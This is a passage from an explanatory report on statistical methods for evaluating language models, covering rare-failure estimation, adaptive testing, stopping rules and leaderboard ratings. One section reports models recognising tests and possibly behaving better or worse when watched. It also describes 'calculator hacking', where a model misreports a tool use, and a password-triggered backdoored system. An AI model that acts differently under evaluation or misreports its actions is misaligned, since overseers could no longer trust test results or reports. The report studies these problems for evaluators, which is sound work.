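Both sets of estimates also used the same judge, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge was accurate. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests when it wrote only its most likely answer, but to 74% when it had 10,000 attempts. False positives could explain part of the increase because, as with Best-of-N attacks, every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply.

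Rewording a request often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

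Angell and colleagues next used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the team split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

### A method that needs only prompts and replies

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour without looking inside the tested model. They measure two ways in which a reply can waste computing resources: running to an extreme length and repeating itself endlessly. Their prompts are random strings of 40 tokens, which they generate from 200 random numbers with the help of another model's vocabulary. For reply length, the method works like this:

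1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest replies.
2. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and reject any change that makes the reply shorter than the shortest of the 100. Continue until there are 900 new samples.
3. Repeat with the longest replies from the new set, until at least a tenth of a set reaches the target length.
4. Multiply the share of the last set that reaches the target by 0.1 for each earlier selection.

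For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have produced only about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimated probability was 1.3%.

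Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary random sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs of their method was within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They make no claims about the method's accuracy for much rarer behaviour.

These probabilities also don't measure how often real users will see the behaviour, because real users don't type random tokens. Taking the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some results by a factor of up to 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong reply fell from 55% to 0.9%.

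The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees. A reply of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but a polite refusal may not show how close the model came to revealing someone's address. Without that information, the first selection would have no basis for choosing.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, instead starts from past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, with identifying information removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecast is the share of replies that a judge flags. After release, they apply the same judge to real traffic and compare the rates.

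OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four models. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, before looking at the production data. The median error across models was a factor of 1.5.

Overall, the simulation predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as the previous model's rates did. The simulation was more useful where the rates had changed. It was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

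The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the live product. If the software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

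The comparison with real traffic is a stronger check than the other methods have had, but it does not test the judge. If the judge had the same false-positive rate before and after release, the two measured rates of the behaviour would agree even if both were too high.

Like any random sample, the simulation can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. With a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times daily, but a sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

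Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. If conversations about medicines make up 1% of traffic but 50% of the sample, each failure found there would count one-fiftieth as much as it would in a representative sample. This is importance sampling applied to the questions instead of the replies, so evaluators can do it without access to the model's weights, as long as they know the true share of each kind of conversation.

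Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Queries like those in use, with token probabilities or many replies to each | Larger sets of queries from the same source |
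| Unsafe copy (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | 10,000 ordinary replies per request |
| Repeated selection (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and replies only | Ordinary random sampling in four cases |
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Access to the new model and past conversations | Rates in real use after release |

### Behaviour tied to a condition missing from the test

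Suppose the retailer changed the format of its order numbers last year. If a customer pastes in an old number, the assistant matches it to the wrong account and reveals a stranger's address. Only one question in 10,000 in the log contains an old number, and the assistant handles all the others correctly. Then the retailer recalls an old kettle, and the share of questions containing old order numbers rises to 20%.

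A test without old order numbers would not reveal this fault, even with thousands of repetitions of the other questions. Fitting a line to the riskiest of those questions would not reveal it either, because the risk jumps instead of rising gradually. Replaying last month's conversations would not help much, since they come from before the recall.

The zero-failure rule works for conditions as well as failures. Write ε for the share of test questions that meet the condition. The chance that none of m independently drawn questions meets it is:

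(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−mε)

Taking logarithms, this chance is at most η if:

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

An evaluator needs about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including a condition that occurs once in 10,000 questions (η is 0.05, so m is 2.996 × 10,000). A 99% chance takes about 46,000.

The formula assumes that the assistant always fails when the condition is present and that the grader always notices. If the assistant fails half the time and the grader catches 90% of failures, the evaluator needs 30,000 / 0.45, or about 67,000 questions. These large numbers apply only to conditions that nobody thought to test. An evaluator who suspected a problem with old order numbers could find it with a handful of questions.

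### Lower bounds on the evaluator's error

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how accurately any evaluator could estimate a system's failure rate in use when such a condition exists. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time.

The proof compares two systems. One is always safe, and the other behaves identically unless the condition is present. The condition occurs in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of inputs in use. L is the increase in the failure rate when it is present. For an evaluator who draws m random test inputs, the average error on at least one of the two systems must be at least:

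(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

With the retailer's figures (ε = 1/10,000, δ = 20% and L = 1), a test of 1,000 questions has a 90.5% chance of containing no old order number. The bound is therefore 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points.

If no old order number appears, the faulty assistant's replies look exactly like those of a perfect one, so the evaluator has to report the same failure rate for both, although the true rates are 20% and 0%. The best compromise is about 9.5%, which gives an average error of about 9.5 points for either assistant. Srivastava's argument is sound, but his bound is only half as large because his proof uses a cruder step. With 30,000 questions, the bound falls to 0.25 points.

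An evaluator could instead choose each question in light of earlier replies. To show that this can't always help, Srivastava scatters the triggering inputs at random, so that any new question has the same chance ε of being one, however cleverly the evaluator chose it. The lower bound is then:

(ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε)

With the same numbers, this bound is only 0.00225 percentage points, about 2,000 times smaller than the bound for random test inputs. The triggers are scattered without regard to what users ask, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test. The faulty system therefore fails on only about one in 10,000 queries, and an evaluator who reported a failure rate of zero would be wrong by 0.01 percentage points. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean 100,000 failures a day, but this bound doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator could miss a failure rate of 20%.

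For that, Srivastava also assumes that the inputs in use contain something like a password that the evaluator can't guess. He proves that a system could then be unsafe on every input in use while no evaluator with realistic computing power could find the fault from outside. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography, and on the assumption that the evaluator can't calculate which inputs would work as passwords.

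All these results are about the worst systems that someone could construct. Srivastava acknowledges that they don't show that ordinary trained models behave this way. Real faults often come with related errors. An assistant that misreads old order numbers may also misread other unusual numbers, which could lead an evaluator to the fault.

The work is also a single-author preprint, and it contains errors. Its extension to partly visible faults gives an adaptive bound of zero in the case where it should reproduce the main result. The proof of another theorem, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains abandoned calculations. The bound for random test inputs doesn't depend on either result, and the compromise argument above confirms it independently.

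### When the model can recognise a test

Almost every test could lack one condition found in real use, which is input that doesn't look like a test. A model that behaved differently when it thought the conversation was real would do so often in use and hardly ever in the test.

Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and in under 1% of real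 conversations.

A model that recognises a test could bias the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of such suspicions on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test but went ahead with a hazardous pour because it thought it was probably expected to complete the task.

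Experiments that change recognition directly are more informative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises a similar study in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. However, Kaplan cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

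A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading the model's reasoning can't establish whether it recognised a particular test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* therefore treats the rate at which models mention being tested as a lower bound on the rate at which they recognise tests.

A large test can measure very little if the assistant recognises most of the items as tests. Suppose an assistant recognises 99% of test items and never fails on those, but fails 1% of the time when it believes a conversation is real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.01%, so the evaluator would need about 30,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.95%, or 95 times as high. The effects measured so far are much smaller. If recognition fully explained the difference in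 *SayDo*, a test that DeepSeek's model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by a factor of about 1.6.

Confidence intervals don't include this error, because they assume that the test items are a random sample of the inputs the model receives in real use. If the model can recognise a test, a bound of one failure in 1,000 from that test applies only to inputs that look like it. Extending the bound to real use requires separate evidence that the model behaves the same way there as in the test.

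Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But similar averages don't rule out a cue that appears in only a few conversations. An outside evaluator without recent conversations may also have no equally realistic material. Kaplan describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

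## Spending a limited number of queries

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies with no failures, and detecting a 3-point gap between two assistants takes about 2,200 questions. Few evaluators can run every test they want, so they have to decide which questions to ask, how often to repeat each one and when to stop.

### New questions or repeated answers

The variance of a score from n questions, each answered K times, is (V + S/K)/n, where V comes from the choice of questions and S from variation in the answers to each question. Adding questions reduces both parts, but a new question can take much more effort than another answer to an old one, because someone has to write it and work out the correct answer.

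Write c_q for the cost of each item and c_s for the cost of each answer, including its grading. A budget B then pays for n = B / (c_q + K × c_s) items, which gives:

variance = (V + S/K) × (c_q + K × c_s) / B

Multiplied out, this contains one term that grows with K (V × c_s × K) and one that shrinks (S × c_q / K). Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so the best number of answers per item is:

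K = √( (S/V) × (c_q/c_s) )

In Miller's case of evenly spread success rates, S/V is 2. If an item costs $4 and an answer costs $0.50, c_q/c_s is 8, and K is √16 = 4. A budget of $1,800 would buy:

| Answers per item (K) | Items | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 360 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 300 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 225 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 150 | 2.5 |

Asking each question 2 or 8 times instead of 4 raises the variance by only 11%, so a rough estimate of S/V from a small pilot is good enough. If the evaluator already has thousands of unused questions with known answers, c_q is close to zero and it is best to ask each question once.

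When two systems answer the same questions, the paired question noise ω² replaces V, S_A + S_B replaces S, and c_s becomes the price of one answer from each system, here $1. Repeats are more valuable in this case because pairing removes much of the question noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs of one model, the standard error from answers was about six times the standard error from questions. At these prices, that ratio would justify √(36 × 4) = 12 answers per item from each system.

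### Dividing a judge's calls

An evaluator who pays for repeated judgments must also choose how to divide them among replies. If a judge gives one reply a 2 every time, a single call is enough, but a reply that gets anything from 1 to 5 needs many. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) send each new call to the reply with the largest s²/R, where s² is the variance of the judge's scores for that reply and R is the number of calls it has had so far.

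Suppose three replies have variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, and the budget is 20 calls. Dividing the calls in proportion to variance gives the replies 1, 4 and 15 calls, so each average has a standard error of 0.32. With an even split, the third reply's average would have a standard error of 0.47.

These variances are unknown in advance, so the method estimates them by first making the same number of calls for every reply. It deliberately estimates high to avoid making too few further calls for a reply whose first few scores happened to agree.

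Saha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings. Two small judges graded four qualities, such as correctness. They report that the method needs about half as many calls as an even division to bring the largest error on any reply down to the same level. The results in their table are more mixed. Across the eight combinations of judge and quality, 50,000 adaptive calls beat 100,000 evenly divided ones in four and did worse in the other four. The first estimates used about 20,000 calls, and with a badly chosen setting the advantage almost disappeared by 50,000 calls.

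This rule limits the error in the worst-measured reply. An evaluator who needs only the average score of those replies should make the number of calls for each reply proportional to its standard deviation s instead of its variance. This second rule is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices and reliability.

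All of these methods treat the judge's long-run average as the right score, but that average can be wrong. The judge gives the 60-day refund reply about 4.5 when it deserves a 1, and 50,000 calls, or 50 per reply, would only confirm the 4.5. After the first few calls, the money is probably better spent on human labels.

### Random and stratified samples

An evaluator who can ask only 500 of a test's 14,000 questions can draw them at random. This requires no knowledge of earlier systems, and the usual formulas for the standard error apply.

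*Stratified sampling* divides the questions into groups and draws a fixed number from each. Suppose half of the retailer's questions are about deadlines, which the assistant gets right 90% of the time, and half are about lost receipts, which it gets right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the score on one randomly drawn question has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the analyst draws equal numbers from the two groups, the mix of questions no longer varies by chance, and the variance per question falls to the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. The analyst then needs 19% fewer questions for the same precision.

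Neyman's rule would put five-eighths of the questions in the less predictable receipts group, which lowers the variance to 0.16. The analyst must then weight the two groups' averages equally, because each group makes up half of real questions.

### Which questions are most informative

Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys, gives every item its own difficulty. In the two-parameter version, a system of ability z answers an item correctly with probability:

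P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(z − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which success is 50% likely. The discrimination a controls how steeply the probability of success rises with ability around that point. Earlier systems usually have a mean ability of 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.

*Fisher information* measures how much one answer narrows down the ability:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item that the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly has an information of 0.25a². If the chance is 95%, the information is 0.0475a², or 19% as much, so it takes more than five such items to replace one at 50%. At 99%, it is about 4% as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total.

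Because P depends on the system, an item that is almost useless for testing a strong model can be ideal for a weak one. *Adaptive testing* therefore chooses each item based on the earlier answers.

### One adaptive test, step by step

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe a method called ATLAS. Its response model also allows for lucky guesses, but the procedure would be the same without them:

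1. Fit each item's parameters to the answers of many earlier models.
2. Assume that the new model has average ability, and ask an item of average difficulty.
3. Update the estimated ability after the answer.
4. Find the five unused items with the most information at this estimate, and ask one of them at random, so that the test doesn't always rely on the same few items.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with at least 30 items and at most 500.
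6. Convert the ability into an expected accuracy on the full test.

The table follows a simplified test in which every item has a discrimination of 2 and the next item is always about as difficult as the current estimate. The estimate is the most probable ability, starting from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | Estimated ability | Standard error |
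|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Each well-chosen item adds about 1 to the total information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 10 items and reaching 0.1 takes about 100.

### How much these methods save

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with 5,600 items, ATLAS estimated ability with an average error of 0.157 after 41 items, compared with 0.240 for 100 randomly chosen items.

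Adaptive selection has a smaller advantage for estimating accuracy, the number most people want. On the three tests in the main results, 30 to 70 adaptive items estimated full-test accuracy with average errors of 2.0 to 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 to 4.9 points for 100 random items. Random selection therefore achieves most of the advertised saving of up to 90%, if an error of a few points is acceptable. Adaptive selection then needs about 30% to 70% fewer items than random selection. An error of a few points would hide many of the differences between competing models.

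*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to outputs with continuous scores, such as summaries and translations. It replaces the chance of a right answer with an expected score μ between 0 and 1, and assumes the score's variance is proportional to μ(1 − μ). The method concentrates testing on neighbouring models in the ranking whose order is still unclear, and tends to test the cheaper model when either would do.

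They measured success with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the main experiment, the methods ranked four models at a time with about 2% of the items. In the second experiment, they ranked three models from families that had played no part in fitting the item parameters:

| Choice of items | Tau, main experiment | Tau, new model families |
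|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fixed subset that best separated earlier models | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.62 means 81%. The fixed subset and the adaptive method each did best on four of the nine combinations of task and metric. But with new families, the fixed subset ranked the models in roughly reverse order on both metrics for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its results showed no sign of this.

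When the adaptive method ranked one model above another, the ranking was correct 99% of the time. This was partly because it classed 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% after full testing.

The 2% also leaves out the queries needed to fit the item parameters. For each split of the data, 17 models had to answer every item at four temperature settings, or 68 full runs. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the method makes up for these queries after about 70 further evaluations on the same data. A company choosing between two assistants would not run that many, so the method would save it queries only if someone else had already published the item-level results.

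Simpler ways of using past results can work almost as well. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) presents BestRand, which picks a random subset of questions that closely reproduces the results of earlier models. Its advantage was largest when only a few earlier models were available, and it stayed close to the best alternatives when there were hundreds or thousands.

### Testing a model unlike the earlier ones

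Selected questions can predict a full score only if the same questions are hard for the new model as for earlier ones. The best-known early result relied on this assumption. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) found that random sampling needed more than 400 questions from the MMLU knowledge test to match 100 selected ones. However, it divided its models into "earlier" and "new" ones at random, so the two groups were alike.

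Evaluators usually want to test a model that is newer and stronger than those used to fit the item parameters. The added error seems manageable when the difference is moderate. When Li and colleagues fitted the parameters on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 and the error in accuracy from 3.2 to 4.4 points.

Large gains in ability are a bigger problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) chose items using only the weakest 50% or 70% of models, then tested the strongest 30%. Random sampling beat every selection method except one, which also starts from a random sample but then corrects it with predictions. Both did clearly worse than the other methods when the tested models were similar to those used to choose the items, so the evaluator has to judge in advance how unusual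 the new model is. For the first test of a much stronger model, a random sample is the safer choice.

Item parameters can also be unreliable when they are estimated from too few earlier models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety tests. They split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated their discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

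A single ability may also summarize safety poorly. In the same data, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three factors explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a short test that treats safety as one ability could give a model a higher score for refusing too much.

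A new model may also combine strengths and weaknesses as no earlier model did. *Person-fit* statistics can reveal this by comparing the model's pattern of answers with the pattern expected of a model with its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones will stand out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had instructed to be unusually cautious on some items. The check caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models. However, it works best when items vary widely in difficulty, and an adaptive test mostly avoids the very easy and very hard ones.

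### Safety cases that drop out of the test

Choosing informative items can remove the cases a safety evaluator cares about most. If every earlier model refused to explain how to poison a water supply, that request doesn't help distinguish them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 of their 5,255 items because the items had gone unanswered or every model had scored the same on them. This makes sense for comparing those models, but a new model that complied with the poisoning request would be an important finding.

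The short test also can't replace a large sample as evidence of a low failure rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the score on several of their safety tests, a reduction of 97% to 99%. But ten independent random questions without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 26%. Any tighter bound from ten selected items depends on the response model correctly predicting the results of the questions that weren't asked.

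The retailer could avoid most of this loss by always asking the few dozen questions about other customers' data and spending the rest of its budget on questions drawn at random from the log with known probabilities. Weighting each answer by one over its probability of selection then gives an unbiased estimate for the whole log. Adaptive testing would still be useful for an early comparison of several candidate assistants.

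*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening tests and found no proportion of items that is always safe to remove. Telling apart two models with close scores may take almost the full test, and a subset that preserves the overall ranking can still distort the gaps between scores or swap models that rank close together.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who checks the results as they come in can stop as soon as the answer is clear, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose two assistants are equally good, and the retailer compares them after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 questions, stopping if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The retailer will declare a winner about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check. With five separate experiments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. It is lower here because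 the later checks reuse the earlier data.

If the retailer plans five equally spaced looks in advance, it can restore the 5% rate by requiring a gap of 2.41 standard errors at each one. A *confidence sequence* removes the need to plan the looks. It gives an interval after every answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop after any answer for any reason, including running out of money.

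One version for independent scores between 0 and 1 has this margin after n answers:

margin = ½ × √[ 2(nr + 1)/(n²r) × ln( √(nr + 1) / 0.05 ) ]

The evaluator fixes r before the test. A value of 0.016 makes the margin as small as possible at about 500 answers:

| Answers | Ordinary 95% margin at 50% accuracy (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
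| 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

At 500 answers, the margin is as wide as that of an ordinary interval from about 210 answers. That is a lot of precision to lose if the test runs to the end anyway, but the loss is worthwhile if a large difference will probably let the test stop early.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute that uses Bayesian stopping rules. It stops testing once the Bayesian interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points, or has almost stopped shrinking. It also stops repeating individual items once their results are precise enough.

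A Bayesian interval needs no adjustment for repeated looks at the data, because it depends on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. But its accuracy depends on the prior and the statistical model, and it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes the gap to limited data and says the method guarantees an interval's width but not how often it contains the true value.

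Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten answers per item. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the answers while changing the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Part of the saving comes from starting with ten answers per item, which is often more than an evaluator needs. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 answers, so it can't have reached all 200 items. Skipping items may be fine when estimating an average, but not in a safety test where every item covers a different danger.

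Early stopping is also risky when a model almost always fails at a dangerous task. Under a uniform prior, 68 failures in a row would narrow the 97% interval to less than 5 percentage points, but a model with a 1% success rate has a 50% chance of failing that many times in a row. Optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the same simple calculation, stopping would then take 348 failures in a row, which the same model has only a 3% chance of producing.

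With any of these rules, stopping early will overestimate the system if the file lists easy questions first. Inspect, the testing software that optstop plugs into, can shuffle the questions but doesn't by default.

### Time-outs and refused calls

The provider may also limit the test by cutting off long answers, rejecting calls when the service is busy or blocking questions on sensitive subjects. Suppose 40 of the retailer's 500 calls time out, and the assistant gets 267 of the other 460 right. That is 58%, above the old chatbot's 55%. But its accuracy on all 500 could be anywhere from 53.4%, if the missing answers would all have been wrong, to 61.4%, if they would all have been right. The retailer can't be sure the assistant is better until it knows more about the missing answers.

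Missing answers are rarely a random sample. Hard questions take longer, so they time out more often, and safety filters block some subjects far more than others. Suppose a test is half easy questions, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and half hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. If 40% of the hard questions time out, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 75% instead of 70%. Averaging each group separately and weighting the two averages equally gives 70% again, if the time-outs within each group are random.

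Counting missing answers as wrong can create the opposite error. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found that harder questions and longer reasoning led to more empty or cut-off answers because of infrastructure faults. GPT-5.4 lost 2.3% of its answers this way at its highest reasoning setting, enough to push its raw average below the next setting down. A response model that treated the lost answers as missing ranked the highest setting first. This order is more plausible, although nobody knows what the lost answers would have been.

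Response models can also correct for which questions are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated tests with missing results and unequal difficulty, and found that simple averages became unreliable while a two-parameter model recovered the true order. The paper acknowledges that the simulated data also came from a two-parameter model, so the result shows what such a model can do when its assumptions hold.

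Whether a time-out should count as a failure depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A customer who gets no answer about her kettle has not been helped, so the retailer should count time-outs as failures if they would also happen in its shop. An evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous should treat time-outs as missing data, because the model might have succeeded with more time.

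Retrying failed calls is sensible, but retrying until an answer arrives within the time limit favours attempts in which the model reasoned briefly. The evaluator should allow every system the same maximum number of retries, spread the retries over different times of day and report how many calls never succeeded.

### When access lasts only a few days

When access is short, a method that needs few queries can still take too long. Suppose an outside evaluator has a model for five days, can run ten agents at once, and each task takes three hours. That allows 400 runs. An adaptive test of 50 tasks uses each result to choose the next task, so the tasks must run one at a time and would take 150 hours, but the evaluator has only 120. Ling and colleagues list this delay as one of the main drawbacks of adaptive methods. The evaluator could instead choose tasks in batches of ten or use a random sample.

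Running tasks in random order helps keep the results usable if access ends early. The evaluator can divide the tasks into blocks that each contain the same mixture of subjects, and run every system on one block before starting the next. If access ends after three of five blocks, the completed blocks still form a balanced sample. Working in blocks also reduces the effect of endpoint changes on comparisons between systems.

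It can't make up for the missing runs. At the rate in this example, five days without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.75% on tasks like those tested. The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, about four weeks, would support a bound of 0.13%. An evaluator who had planned to test for a limit of one in 500 but had only five days would have to report the weaker bound or leave the question open.

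## Ranking many systems from votes and scores

Suppose the retailer can choose from 20 assistants and wants the one its customers like best. No answer key exists for that, so the retailer could show customers two assistants' replies to the same question and ask which they prefer. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models from votes like these and also lets users declare a tie.

### From votes to ratings

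A model's share of wins depends partly on which opponents it faced. The *Bradley-Terry model* allows for this by giving each system a strength β:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

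Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to get a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. If A beats B with probability p, then:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

Small gaps take many votes to detect. With direct votes between two systems and no ties, 80% power requires about 2.8² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² votes:

| Win rate | Gap (points) | Votes needed to tell it from 50% |
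|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 |

The model can also compare systems that were never matched against each other. If A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, A is about 35 points above B and should win 55% of their contests.

### What a single rating assumes

That inference works only if preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Bradley-Terry would give all three systems the same rating and wrongly predict a 50% win rate for every pair.

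A rating also depends on the mixture of prompts and voters. Suppose system A wins 70% of votes against system B on coding prompts and 40% on everything else. If a third of the prompts are about coding, A and B are level. If half are, A wins 55% overall and moves 35 rating points ahead, although neither system has changed.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, add that the votes have to be an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons has to link every model to every other. Retiring models can weaken both conditions, because a retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts and opponents. They found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

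### Adjusting for style

People, like language-model judges, may reward long or neatly formatted replies. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group where Arena began, describes a way to separate this effect from the rest of a model's rating. It adds a style term to the formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ × z)))

For length, z is based on the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference counts far more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. Fitting the model estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the strengths. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

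Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

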